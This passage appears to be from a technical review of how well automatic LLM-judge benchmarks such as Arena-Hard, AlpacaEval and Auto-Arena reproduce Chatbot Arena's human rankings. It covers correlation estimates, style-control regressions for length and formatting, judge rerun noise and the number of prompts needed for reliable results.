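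*Auto-Arena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) replaces both the fixed prompts and the voters with language models. One model writes the questions. Two others answer them, criticise each other's answers and ask follow-up questions meant to expose weaknesses. A committee of five models then reads the debate, discusses it and votes. The resulting ranking of nine models correlated at 0.917 with Arena's English ranking. The correlation was 0.867 without the debate and 0.883 without the committee's discussion. With nine models, these gaps are equivalent to two or three swaps of neighbouring models, so they are weak evidence that either step helps. Adding six newer models left the correlation almost unchanged, at 0.921.

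MixEval matches real users' queries with similar questions from existing tests that have answer keys, so it doesn't need to judge open-ended answers. For some questions, a language model has to compare a short answer with the correct one, which is far simpler than choosing between two essays. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2025), in *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges*, put the cost at about 10 cents per model, compared with $20 for Arena-Hard. They found a correlation of 0.816 between Arena's ranking of 23 models and the ranking from MixEval's harder subset, which they note is well below what MixEval's developers reported at release.

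### The same benchmarks on different models

Several of these teams also tested Arena-Hard and length-controlled AlpacaEval, so the table shows how results for these two benchmarks vary from team to team. All values are Spearman correlations.

| Calculated by | Models | Arena ranking | Arena-Hard v0.1 | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | Another benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dubois and colleagues | 38 | Overall, by April 2024 | – | 0.98 | – |
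| Li and colleagues | 20 | English, April 2024 | 0.932 | 0.919 | MT-Bench: 0.899 |
| *WildBench* | 14 | Hard English, May 2024 | 0.965 | 0.924 | WildBench: 0.982 |
| Zhao and colleagues | 9 | English, 2024 | 0.857 | 0.821 | Auto-Arena: 0.917 |
| Liu and colleagues | 23 | Overall with style control, April 2025 | 0.905 | 0.746 | MixEval-Hard: 0.816 |

In each of the first four rows, the highest value in the last three columns belongs to the benchmark that the row's team developed. This can happen without any unfairness, because developers usually keep improving a method until it beats the others, and a method that didn't would be harder to publish. It is still a reason to give more weight to a team's figures for other teams' benchmarks.

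The WildBench comparison gives some outside support to Li and colleagues' result for Arena-Hard. It found a correlation of 0.965, almost the same as the 0.967 they found against the ranking on hard prompts. But the check is only partly independent, because nine of its 14 models were also among Li and colleagues' 20, and its Arena-Hard scores came from the published leaderboard.

The correlations from Zhao and colleagues may be lower mostly by chance, because they cover so few models. Some of their nine models probably had no published scores on these benchmarks. Without ties, a Spearman correlation across nine models must be a multiple of 1/60, and their 0.857 for Arena-Hard is not. That figure is possible with seven or eight models, and their 0.821 for AlpacaEval is possible with seven. With eight models, the 95% confidence interval around 0.857 runs from roughly 0.4 to 0.97, which includes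 Li and colleagues' 0.932.

The study by Liu and colleagues is more informative because it covers more and newer models. Every benchmark of this kind that they tested correlated less closely with Arena than its developers had reported, and AlpacaEval and MixEval fell the most. They suggest that stronger models made ranking harder, and their published scores support this. Across all 23 models, Arena-Hard's correlation with Arena is 0.905. Recalculating from those scores gives 0.34 for the ten models that Arena ranks highest and 0.86 for the other 13. Among the top ten, Arena-Hard ranks Gemini 1.5 Flash and Qwen 2.5 72B third and fourth, while Arena ranks them ninth and tenth.

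A correlation estimated from ten models is very uncertain, and selecting models by their Arena rank itself lowers the correlation somewhat. Even so, a developer choosing among those ten models could not have relied on the 0.905 correlation. The order of the benchmarks also changes. MixEval-Hard has a much lower correlation than Arena-Hard on the full set but a higher one among the top ten, at 0.49. Length-controlled AlpacaEval's correlation among the top ten is 0.16.

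The correlation also depends on which model families are in the set. AlpacaEval ranks Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest model of that generation, below Gemma 2 9B, a much smaller Google model. Arena ranks the Llama model 11 places above Gemma among the 23 models. AlpacaEval also ranks several other Llama models lower than Arena does. Six of the 23 models are Llamas, so a disagreement about this one family counts several times in the correlation. A set with fewer Llama models would probably have produced a higher correlation.

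Liu and colleagues' results also cast doubt on how much style control helps. Like Li and colleagues, they compared Arena-Hard with Arena's style-controlled ranking, but applying style control to the benchmark lowered the correlation from 0.905 to 0.882. Part of the reason is that style control moved Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Arena ranks eighth of the 23, up to second place. The two studies do not directly contradict each other, because they used different models and Liu and colleagues' reference ranking covered all prompts instead of only hard ones. But the improvement behind the 98.6% figure does not seem to be general.

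Raju and colleagues report a much lower Spearman correlation, 0.30, for length-controlled AlpacaEval on ten models, but this figure is probably a mistake. They report it alongside the impossible 0.187 for Arena-Hard. A correlation of 0.30 means that at least 12 of the 45 pairs are in the wrong order. AlpacaEval's other results in the same table imply that it confidently reversed two pairs and failed to separate 12. At least ten of those 12 would then have to be in the wrong order, whereas guessing would misorder about six. Raju and colleagues also list the same correlation, 0.0787, for three judges whose agreement scores differ by up to ten percentage points. The agreement scores are more believable, and they are also higher for Arena-Hard (75.5%) than for AlpacaEval (64.4%).

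### How well would any test of ability do?

Strong language models are usually better than weak ones at most tasks, so even a test that ignores voters' preferences should partly match the arena ranking. Tests with answer keys show how much correlation general ability alone can produce.

Spangher, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Project MPG*, compared how Arena and MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge exam, ranked about a dozen models. The rankings had a correlation of 0.85, not far below the results for Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval. In 2023, MMLU had failed to show the difference between LLaMA-13B and Vicuna-13B, but only Vicuna had been trained for conversation. Nearly all the models in the 2024 comparison were chat assistants, which probably helps explain why MMLU scores predicted Arena votes so well.

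Spangher and colleagues also built a shorter test from questions on facts, social bias, mathematics and computing. Its scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.92 with Arena's, compared with 0.77 for MMLU, and they present this as an improvement. Pearson's correlation measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. The shorter test's rank correlation with Arena was 0.69, lower than MMLU's. The better match for Arena therefore depends on whether a reader cares about the order of the models or the spacing of their scores.

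Other results for tests with answer keys are lower. On up to nine models, Zhao and colleagues found correlations of 0.56 for MMLU, 0.37 for GPQA, the expert-level science exam, and −0.15 for the Open LLM Leaderboard, an average of six tests. *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?* (2025) reports correlations of up to 0.70 for private tests built from scientific preprints, in which a model must order pieces of text or predict what follows. Zhao and colleagues' figures come from too few models to establish how weak the correlation usually is for knowledge tests. With nine models, a correlation of 0.56 is compatible with a true value anywhere from nearly zero to about 0.9.

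IFEval consists of 541 prompts with instructions that a simple program can check, so it needs neither voters nor a judge model. In Liu and colleagues' comparison of 23 models, its lenient scores had a correlation of 0.919 with Arena's style-controlled ranking, slightly above Arena-Hard's 0.905. For Arena's ranking without style control, the correlation was 0.893 for IFEval and 0.936 for Arena-Hard. IFEval was designed to test whether models follow precise instructions, and its checks don't measure whether an essay is interesting or a piece of advice is sound.

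A correlation of about 0.9 across models of very different strength is weak evidence that a benchmark measures voters' preferences, because differences in general ability alone can produce a correlation nearly as high. A developer who only needs a rough placement could still run IFEval without paying for a judge. Averaging a model's ranks on IFEval and Arena-Hard gave a correlation of 0.946, higher than either benchmark's alone, which suggests that each measures something the other doesn't.

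Not every measure reproduces Arena's ranking well. On the 14 models in the WildBench comparison, average answer length had a correlation of only 0.376 with Arena's ranking, and random Arena prompts did much worse than the ones selected for Arena-Hard. None of these studies reports how well a benchmark predicts the votes after controlling for a test that is cheap to run, such as IFEval, which would be a more demanding comparison.

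### Version 2.0

The Arena-Hard results above are all for v0.1. Don-Yehiya and colleagues provide an outside estimate for v2.0, based on 22 models and Arena's text leaderboard. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge and o3-mini as the baseline, they found a Kendall correlation of 0.486, compared with 0.80 to 0.94 in Li and colleagues' results for v0.1. Don-Yehiya and colleagues don't give Spearman correlations, but a Kendall correlation of 0.486 usually corresponds to a Spearman correlation of about 0.67.

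This test differed from the setup v2.0's developers intended. It used open-weight models as judges instead of Gemini 2.5 or GPT-4.1, applied no style control, and pooled the 500 hard prompts with the 250 creative writing prompts, using one baseline for both. The official benchmark scores the two sets separately, and those scores might match the corresponding Arena categories better than this pooled ranking matches the general leaderboard.

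Tests by Don-Yehiya and colleagues make some explanations for the weak match less likely. Using a single baseline loses information, but comparing every pair of models directly raised the correlation only to 0.495. With the best of the five judges, the correlation was 0.514 by the same method. More prompts of the same kind would probably not help much either, since the average correlation for the direct comparisons barely changed as the researchers increased the sample from 50 prompts to 750.

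If a ranking stays about equally far from Arena's as the sample grows, the difference is probably systematic. The judges may use different criteria from the voters, or models may compare differently on code, mathematics and fiction than on other prompts. Most of the 22 models were also strong, which makes any ranking of them harder to reproduce. Using the official judge, scoring the two parts separately and comparing them with the matching Arena categories could show how much each of these factors contributes.

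### Newer models and smaller samples

Evidence on the models of 2026 is even scarcer. *LivingArena* (2026) presents an automatic arena in which models test one another with questions and a committee checks the answers. It also reruns Auto-Arena's method on the same ten models. The two rankings are essentially uncorrelated (−0.018). Auto-Arena ranks Claude Opus 4.7 first and GPT-5.5 fifth, while LivingArena ranks Claude Opus 4.7 seventh and GPT-5.5 first.

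The comparison involves no human votes, but it limits how well the two methods can match Arena. Their rankings have a correlation of about zero, so at least one of them must have a correlation of 0.70 or less with Arena's ranking of the same ten models. Auto-Arena's 0.92 from 2024 therefore may not hold for current models. The correlation between the two automatic rankings is 0.552 on questions for which Auto-Arena's judge had a reference answer and −0.236 on the others. This suggests that the difficulty is mostly in judging answers to questions without an answer key, though ten models are few for such a comparison.

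High correlations still appear when the sample is small. *DR-Arena* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) ranked six research agents, which are systems that search the web over many steps and write up what they find. A language model, Gemini 3 Pro, collects linked web pages on a current topic, writes questions that require combining information from them, and marks the answers against the pages. If two agents are close, it makes the next question harder. The paper compared the resulting ranking with Search Arena, a separate Arena leaderboard for models that use web search, as it stood on 3 December 2025.

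The Spearman correlation between the DR-Arena and Search Arena rankings was 0.94, with only the last two agents swapped. Gao and colleagues suggest that voters liked Claude's writing and overlooked invented numbers that the automatic examiner penalised. The two agents were only five points apart on Search Arena, so chance could also explain the swap. The Pearson correlation, which takes account of the gaps between scores, was lower, at 0.74. On Search Arena, GPT-5.1 led by 59 points and the other five agents were within 17 points of each other. On DR-Arena, it led by only 30 points and the other five were spread over 133.

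In the same comparison, correlations for six existing research-agent benchmarks ranged from −0.90 to 0.76, but four of the benchmarks had results for only four of the systems. With four systems, swapping two adjacent systems in the ranking lowers a perfect correlation to 0.8.

DR-Arena's own result is almost as fragile. Fewer than 1% of random orderings of six agents would match this closely, so the method seems to measure something that voters reward. But Search Arena's second, third and fourth agents scored 1142, 1139 and 1138. If the votes had reversed those three, a change of only four points, DR-Arena's correlation would have been 0.71.

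## How much do length and formatting decide the result?

Longer and more heavily formatted answers tend to win more often with both voters and judge models. Length and formatting can move some models many places, but they don't explain most of either ranking. They also make the correlation between the rankings harder to interpret, because a shared preference for them brings the rankings closer together even if neither voters nor judges can recognise a good answer.

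Suppose 20 models are equally accurate and helpful and differ only in the length of their answers. If voters and the judge model both tend to pick longer answers, both will rank the models from longest answers to shortest, and the correlation between the two rankings will be 1.

Real benchmarks are far from this extreme. Li and colleagues calculated how models would score on Arena-Hard-Auto v0.1 if the judge always picked the longer answer. These scores had a Spearman correlation of only 0.165 with the real ones. The small model Llama 3.1 8B wrote the longest answers on the v0.1 leaderboard, averaging 861 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), but scored 21.3%.

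If the two rankings agree partly because both reward the same style, adjusting both for style would lower their correlation. The correlation rose among Li and colleagues' 20 models but fell among the 23 newer models that Liu and colleagues compared. Neither change is large for so few models.

### Adding style to the regression

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced style control to the arena on 28 August 2024. Style control adds the differences in style between the two answers to the Bradley–Terry model:

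P(first answer wins) = sigmoid(X·β + Z·γ)

- **β** is the list of model strengths.
- **X** identifies the two models, as in the ordinary fit, so X·β is the first model's lead in strength.
- **Z** lists the differences between the two answers in length and in the numbers of headings, bold passages and lists.
- **γ** gives the weight of each style difference.
- **sigmoid(x)** is 1/(1 + exp(−x)), which turns the total into a probability.

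The regression estimates β and γ together from all the battles. It can separate them because a model's answers vary in style from prompt to prompt. If a model beats the same opponent more often when its answer is relatively long, the regression attributes the extra wins to length. The style-controlled ranking then uses only β.

The length difference is relative to the combined length of the two answers:

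(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

For answers of 500 and 520 tokens, this is −20/1,020, or about −0.02. For answers of 20 and 40 tokens, the same 20-token gap gives −20/60, or about −0.33, which is 17 times as large. LMSYS then rescales each style difference so that the weights are comparable.

LMSYS estimated a weight of 0.249 for length, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. If the rescaling divides by the standard deviation, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer gains the equivalent of 43 Arena points. Suppose model A's answers are typically one standard deviation longer than model B's, and A wins 60% of their battles, which corresponds to a lead in strength of 0.405. Length accounts for 0.249 of that lead, and the remaining 0.156 corresponds to a win rate of 54%.

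AlpacaEval also uses a regression to correct for length, but it measures the difference as

tanh((length of A − length of B) / σ)

where σ is the standard deviation of the length differences, and tanh is a function that flattens out at −1 and 1. If σ were 200 tokens, both pairs in the example would get the same value, −0.10. An answer 1,000 tokens longer than its rival would already be almost at the maximum of 1, so extra length beyond that would hardly change the correction.

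Li and colleagues prefer the relative measure because 20 extra tokens matter less in a long answer. That seems right for long answers, but the measure can exaggerate differences between very short ones. If one model names the capital of France in a single token and another writes a 12-token sentence, the difference is 0.85, the same as between answers of 500 and 6,000 tokens.

### What the adjustment did to Arena's ranking

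LMSYS wanted to explain why GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, ranked so high and why Claude ranked lower than many users' experience suggested. The table shows some of the changes in the overall ranking.

| Model | Original rank | Adjusted for length | Adjusted for formatting | Adjusted for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
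| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

On hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from second place to a tie for first, and GPT-4o mini fell from fourth to eleventh. Llama 3.1 405B gained only one place on hard prompts and its overall rank did not change, although the post describes it as rising substantially.

These changes look large partly because many models were tied. Four of the five models in the table started in sixth place, so a modest change in score could move a model past several others.

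Length has by far the largest weight in the LMSYS regression, yet adjusting for formatting helped Claude 3 Opus more than adjusting for length did. A model's rank depends on both how much voters care about each feature and how much the model's style differs from its rivals'. Length and formatting also overlap, because long answers have room for more lists. When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the weight for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111, so much of the apparent preference for lists was probably a preference for longer answers.

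Arena still uses this method, which its *FAQ* describes as an extension of the Bradley–Terry model. It publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without style control. According to its changelog, Arena made the version without style control the default for search in August 2025 because style affected those votes differently. This implies that style control was already the default for ordinary chat. LMArena found that the style weights stayed fairly stable in its data from April to July 2025, so the style preference was not limited to the 2024 votes.

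Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) reports a similar pattern in a rival arena, which ranks models by votes from users of the company's own chat application. These users occasionally compare their current model's answer with another model's. An answer 2,000 tokens longer than its rival won 67% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. These raw figures include any quality advantage that wordier models had. When Scale AI adjusted for length, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from first to fourth and Gemini 2.5 Flash from fifth to tenth.

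### Asking a model for more detail

Votes alone can't show whether a longer answer won because of its length or its quality. An experiment can better separate the two by instructing a model to change its style. Li and colleagues told three models to answer in different styles, then scored them on Arena-Hard-Auto v0.1 with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. Some instructions concerned markdown, the markup that chat sites display as headings, bold text and lists. Each cell in the table gives the score without style control, then the score with it.

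| Instruction | Llama 3.1 70B | Gemini 1.5 Flash | GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.5 → 41.7 | 78.6 → 75.5 | 23.1 → 33.2 |
| Give as much detail as possible | 53.5 → 39.8 | 80.0 → 71.2 | 25.6 → 28.9 |
| Use as much markdown as possible | 44.9 → 34.9 | 74.5 → 69.3 | 22.0 → 27.9 |
| Never use markdown | 37.5 → 39.9 | 61.7 → 62.5 | 18.0 → 30.4 |
| Be chatty | 44.3 → 39.5 | 68.2 → 61.5 | 17.1 → 27.3 |

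Without style control, the request for detail raised all three scores. Llama gained nine points by writing answers that were 38% longer on average. The instruction gave the model no new knowledge but may have led it to include useful steps it would otherwise have left out. Scores from the experiment are comparable only with each other, because the same Llama model scores 55.7% on the paper's main leaderboard, which differs from its score in the experiment by more than the effect of the instruction.

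With style control, Llama scored 39.8 when instructed to give detailed answers, slightly below its 41.7 without an instruction. Li and colleagues conclude that developers cannot raise style-controlled scores by manipulating length or markdown. The experiment supports this for the instructions they tried, none of which raised any model's adjusted score. But they did not test an instruction to give short answers, which could raise the score if the adjustment deducts too much for length.

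The adjustment may deduct too much for some models, because it applies the same style weights to every model even though the benefit of extra detail varied. Asking Gemini for more detail raised its score by only 1.4 points before the adjustment, and left it 4.3 points below its uninstructed version afterward. The longer answers could also have been worse, for example because they contained more mistakes.

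Some instructions still changed scores a lot after the adjustment. Gemini lost 13 points when told not to use markdown and 14 when told to be chatty. Style control doesn't measure chattiness. It also doesn't count code blocks, which markdown uses to set code apart from text. Losing them could make answers to programming questions harder to read. The instructions may also have made the content worse, which a good judge should penalise.

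### How far surface features predict the votes

In *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (August 2026), Chen, Chen and colleagues tested how well programs that used only the surface form of two answers could predict which one people had preferred. The programs matched 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench's data. If those votes exclude ties, the comparable figures are 50% for guessing and 81% for agreement between two people, so surface features alone cover more than half the gap between them.

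Surface features did not necessarily cause two-thirds of the votes, because MT-Bench's voters compared six models of very different strength, and the stronger ones may also have written longer, tidier answers. A program could then predict the voters' choice from length and formatting even if the voters had considered only the content. But the result shows that a judge model could agree with many of these votes without understanding the answers, so a high agreement rate is weaker evidence of good judgement than it looks.

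A simple correction for length can backfire. Chen and colleagues give the example of RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs for testing models that score other models' answers. Its designers tried to remove the advantage of length by requiring the better answer to be no longer than the worse one. As a result, always choosing the shorter answer was correct for 59.7% of the pairs. Style control is less crude because it estimates the effect of length from the data instead of fixing which answer may be longer.

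Newer judge models may have little preference for longer answers. Chen and colleagues cite a 2026 audit that found negligible length bias in all 21 judges it tested, across about 541,000 judgments. If that holds for the judges in automatic benchmarks, Li and colleagues' results with GPT-4-Turbo may overstate today's length bias.

A judge that ignores style can still miss differences in substance. Chen and colleagues also had seven judge models assess whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence. The judges kept their verdict 94.5% of the time when an edit changed only a claim's wording or format, but they changed it only 31.9% of the time when an edit altered the claim's meaning enough to require a different verdict. The test used single scientific claims rather than pairs of chat answers, but a judge that misses such changes could also miss an overconfident answer on Arena-Hard-Auto.

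### Does style control remove real quality?

The case for style control is strongest when style is easy to change. A user who always asks for brief, plain-text answers gains nothing from a model's habit of writing long, formatted ones. Without style control, a developer could also raise a model's rank by making it wordier, without improving its knowledge or reasoning. The experiment with Llama shows that this worked on v0.1.

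But working through the steps of a reasoning question may make an answer both longer and better, an example LMSYS gives. The regression cannot separate voters' liking for the extra words from their liking for the reasoning in them, so it may treat part of a real advantage as style. LMSYS acknowledged this in 2024 and hoped to run randomised trials. A trial could show voters the same content at two lengths, which would separate the effects more clearly than past votes can.

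The same problem arises when Scale AI adjusts for loading time. Its users tended to prefer answers that took longer to load, perhaps because they took the delay as a sign of careful thought, so Scale AI treats loading time as a style feature. Adjusting for it alone moved the version of Claude Opus 4.1 that reasons before answering from second place to seventh. But reasoning takes time, and the reasoning versions of Claude did better than the ordinary versions on difficult prompts, so the adjustment probably also removed some credit for better answers.

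The unadjusted ranking is closer to what voters prefer when they see each model's answers as written. The adjusted ranking is more useful to someone who plans to control the style with instructions, provided that the model keeps its other strengths when its style changes. Gemini's drop after the instruction to avoid markdown suggests that models don't always keep them.

The adjustment can also remove too little, because it covers only measured features. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues, April 2025) added emoji and tone to the arena's regression. A language model sorted the answers into five tones, from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Adjusting for tone and emoji along with style lowered the ranks of Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, and raised Claude 3.7.

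Once the regression accounted for model strength, length and formatting, tone had a much smaller effect. The largest weight for any tone was less than a fifth of the weight for length, and the weight for emoji was close to zero. Much of the 64% win rate therefore probably came from other differences between the answers. A more positive tone was not always an advantage. Very negative answers beat mildly negative ones 65% of the time, probably because some users asked the models to insult them.

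Even this broader adjustment doesn't directly measure flattery or unjustified confidence. Some flattery might be labelled "very positive", but the tone labels, by design, don't reflect whether an answer is true. A confident falsehood in a calm, factual tone would be labelled neutral. Because voters slightly disfavoured neutral answers, adjusting for tone would slightly raise the score of the model that wrote the falsehood.

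## Would the same test give the same ranking again?

Scores still vary by chance after adjusting for style. When the same judge model scores the same Arena-Hard-Auto answers again, many individual verdicts change, but a tested model's total score moves by only about a point. That can still move the model several places if other models have nearly equal scores. Small score changes can also reorder Arena's top models, because their scores are close too.

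### One comparison, judged again

Yorke tested how much results change between runs on the 500 hard prompts of Arena-Hard v2.0. GPT-4.1 judged the same answers from GPT-4.1 mini and the baseline, o3-mini, three times in one day under the default instructions. Each prompt counted as a win, loss or tie, based on the average of its two verdicts. The outcome changed from one run to another on 21.2% of prompts, a figure called the test–retest disagreement. GPT-4.1 mini scored 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5 in the three runs, with the five possible verdicts spaced evenly instead of strong wins counting three times.

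Yorke used a fixed version of GPT-4.1 and set its temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks words, to zero. In theory, the model should then write the same text every time, but cloud services process many users' requests together, and the other requests in a batch can cause tiny rounding differences. If these change one word, the rest of the judge's explanation can change too. Ayyagari (2026) names this as a likely cause in *Pinned and Still Unstable* but does not test it.

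Most changes were into or out of a tie, and 2.0% of prompts switched from a win for one model to a win for the other. The outcome changed for 43% of prompts that were exactly tied in a separate run, compared with about 5% of those with a strong preference. Yorke deliberately chose two models with nearly equal published scores, so a less evenly matched pair would probably give more stable outcomes.

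The score barely moved because the changes went both ways. Between the first two runs, 105 prompts changed outcome, 56 in favour of GPT-4.1 mini and 49 in favour of o3-mini. If each change were worth half a win, GPT-4.1 mini's net gain of seven would move the score by 0.7 points, while 105 changes in one direction would move it by more than ten. If each change were equally likely to go either way, an imbalance of about ten would be typical.

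Even so, a point was enough to change the model's rank. Using Arena-Hard's own scoring, Yorke ranked GPT-4.1 mini among 27 other models, and it came 11th, 7th and 11th. Several models ranked near it were within about two points of each other. The verdicts on the other models stayed fixed, so rejudging all 28 would probably have changed the ranks more.

### Changing the instructions or the judge

Yorke also varied three parts of the instructions, which gave eight setups. "Accuracy first" puts correctness above helpfulness. "Verdict only" drops the explanation and several other instructions. The "coding note" describes every prompt as a coding task, although nearly half are mathematics. Yorke ran each new setup twice.

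| Setup | Average score | Outcomes that differ from the default | Outcomes that change on a rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 53.5 | – | 21.2% |
| Coding note | 53.9 | 23.3% | 17.7% |
| Accuracy first | 53.0 | 26.9% | 19.3% |
| Accuracy first, coding note | 53.1 | 28.2% | 19.3% |
| Verdict only | 49.4 | 41.6% | 5.6% |
| Verdict only, coding note | 49.9 | 37.7% | 7.0% |
| Accuracy first, verdict only | 49.5 | 46.6% | 2.0% |
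| All three changes | 49.7 | 44.3% | 3.4% |

Some of each difference from the default would have appeared on a rerun anyway, so Yorke subtracts the average test–retest disagreement of the two setups. This leaves 6.7 percentage points for accuracy first, although the score hardly changed, and 28.2 points for verdict only. The coding note adds 3.8 points, mostly on the mathematics prompts, where the note is wrong.

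The verdict-only setup lowered the score by 4.09 points because more verdicts changed to ties (31.4% of prompts) than from ties (6.2%). Ties pull a score towards 50, and all four verdict-only setups score within a point of 50.

The verdict-only setups were also the most repeatable, but that does not make them better, because a judge that always picked the first answer would also give the same verdicts every time.

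In May, Yorke ran the test with other judges, once each. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the score barely changed, but 38.3% of outcomes differed from GPT-4.1's, 19 percentage points more than when GPT-4.1 repeated its own test. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, slightly fewer outcomes differed (35.0%), but the score fell because the changes favoured o3-mini overall. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) also found that the choice of judge model mattered more than the instructions or rating scale, though on different tasks, such as rating how toxic a sentence is.

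Only 131 of 496 prompts kept the same outcome in all 17 of the GPT-4.1 runs, so a developer can't rely on a single verdict to learn whether an update made a particular answer worse. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models judge 29 pairs of answers 50 times each. On average, the majority verdict from 11 runs had a 95% chance of matching the majority from all 50. Those runs used a temperature of 1 and varied the order of the answers, so fewer might be enough at temperature zero. Repeating a comparison shows only which answer a judge usually prefers, and that may still be the worse one.

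### Rerunning a whole leaderboard

Ayyagari had four judges assess ten models on Arena-Hard-Auto v0.1 and two other benchmarks, ten times each. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, 4.9% of the Arena-Hard verdicts changed on a rerun. Some adjacent models in the middle of the rankings swapped places, but the same models made up the top three and the top five every time.

As a judge, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed only 0.13% of its Arena-Hard verdicts between runs, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed 5–10%. With the two Sonnet judges, the models in the top three or top five differed in about half of the comparisons between runs. Yorke's 21.2% is higher than any of these rates of changed verdicts, partly because the two models were close and each outcome combined two verdicts.

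Even if the judge were perfectly consistent, much of the ranking would remain uncertain. With Gemini as the judge, four to six of the nine pairs of models next to each other in the ranking were too close to separate, depending on the benchmark. Ayyagari attributes this mainly to the limited sample of prompts.

Yorke's figures also suggest that rerun noise is the smaller part of the uncertainty. The three default scores have a standard deviation of 0.6 points, while the published-style confidence interval for GPT-4.1 mini implies a standard error of about 1.2. Rerun noise would then account for roughly a quarter of the variance, and removing it entirely by averaging would narrow the interval by only about 13%. This estimate is rough because the two figures use slightly different scoring. Still, a developer with money for more verdicts would usually do better to spend it on new prompts than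 on reruns.

### How many prompts are enough?

More prompts eventually stop helping too, if the result is supposed to hold for other judges. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, separates the noise that varies from prompt to prompt from lasting disagreements between judges about which models are better. In simplified form, the smallest difference between two models that a benchmark can reliably detect is

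1.96 × √(2 × (A/number of prompts + B/number of judges))

where A is the prompt-to-prompt noise and B is the disagreement between judges. Adding prompts shrinks only the first term.

Anand estimated these quantities for win rates by comparing 12 systems with a fixed baseline on 24 prompts, using four judges and both answer orders. With one judge, the smallest detectable difference is 19.1 points for 30 prompts and 10.1 points for 500. Anand's estimate of B implies that it would still be 9.2 points with unlimited prompts.

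Those 9.2 points matter only if the judge might change, so a developer who always uses the same judge can leave them out and use the remaining figure, about four points at 500 prompts. A claim that one model would also beat another under a different judge needs a lead of about ten points. These figures are rough because B comes from only four judges and 11 systems.

Anand collected 53 improvements in win rate from published papers, and 37 were too small to meet the ten-point standard. The median of all 53 was seven points. Some of the 37 would meet the four-point standard, but that would support a claim of improvement only according to that particular judge.

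Scoring individual answers, as MT-Bench does, is less reliable than comparing two answers. Anand measures reliability as the share of variation in the models' average scores that reflects lasting differences between them. On MT-Bench with its own instructions, reliability is 0.75 with either 77 prompts and one judge or 30 prompts and two judges. With one judge, it stays below 0.80 however many prompts are used. The limit for pairwise comparisons is 0.986, though the wide range of models helped raise it.

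High reliability does not guarantee agreement with people. On a set of news summaries with expert ratings, adding items and judges raised reliability from 0.71 to 0.96, but the Kendall correlation with the experts' ranking rose only from 0.60 to 0.71.

### Do verdicts follow from the criteria?

*When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) raises a different objection to Arena-Hard-Auto. Feuer and colleagues tested whether judges' overall verdicts follow from the criteria they are supposed to apply. They replaced the official instructions with their own list of five criteria: correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style. The judge compared the two answers on each criterion and then gave an overall verdict.

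Their first measure, **schematic adherence**, is the share of variation in the overall verdicts that the five criterion scores can explain. It comes from a regression

overall verdict = b₀ + b₁ × correctness + … + b₅ × style + error

or from a version that adds squares and products of the scores, whichever fits better. The rest is unexplained variance:

| Judge | Unexplained variance |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26.2% |
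| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 44.6% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 51.9% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 60.0–60.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87.4–90.5% |

The second measure, **psychometric validity**, tests whether the criteria are consistent and distinct. It is the average of three numbers: how consistent each criterion is across questions (Cronbach's alpha), how clearly each criterion tracks its own underlying factor instead of another's, and 1 minus a measure of overlap between criteria. The criteria were hard to tell apart. In one set of models, most pairs had rank correlations above 0.93.

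Feuer and colleagues conclude that such benchmarks can produce confident rankings that are largely noise. I don't think unexplained variance shows this, because it can be high even when every verdict follows exactly from the criteria.

Suppose a judge considers only correctness on maths prompts and only style on story prompts, with equal numbers of each, and the correctness and style scores are unrelated. One set of weights for all prompts would explain only half of the variance in the judge's overall scores. Feuer and colleagues instructed their judge to decide how much each criterion mattered for the task.

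Technical failures also contributed. The program could not extract about 13–17% of DeepSeek-R1-32B's scores in the two settings without reasoning, and it recorded each missing score as "no preference". The judges were also fairly weak, and none was an official judge for the benchmark.

The criteria may also overlap because the models differ widely in overall quality. The set of models with correlations above 0.93 ranged from OPT-125M, a tiny model from 2022, to GPT-4, and a model that is much better overall will usually be more correct and more complete. It is less clear why conciseness and safety should follow the same order, so the judges may well have let a general impression influence their judgement of every criterion.

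These measures do not capture noise in the usual sense, which is how much results change when the test is repeated. When Feuer and colleagues had the criteria judged one at a time, the scores changed greatly but the order of the models stayed largely the same. Their results are a good reason not to treat a judge's "style" or "correctness" score as a separate measurement, but they are weak evidence that the overall ranking is random.

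### What more votes can fix

More votes narrow Arena's confidence intervals, but those intervals assume that the votes are independent.

*Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) notes that the public data do not identify voters, so one person may have cast many votes. If each voter cast ten votes on a model, and those votes had a correlation of 0.1, the correct confidence interval would be about 38% wider than one that treats the votes as independent. Votes from new people would narrow the interval more than further votes from the same people.

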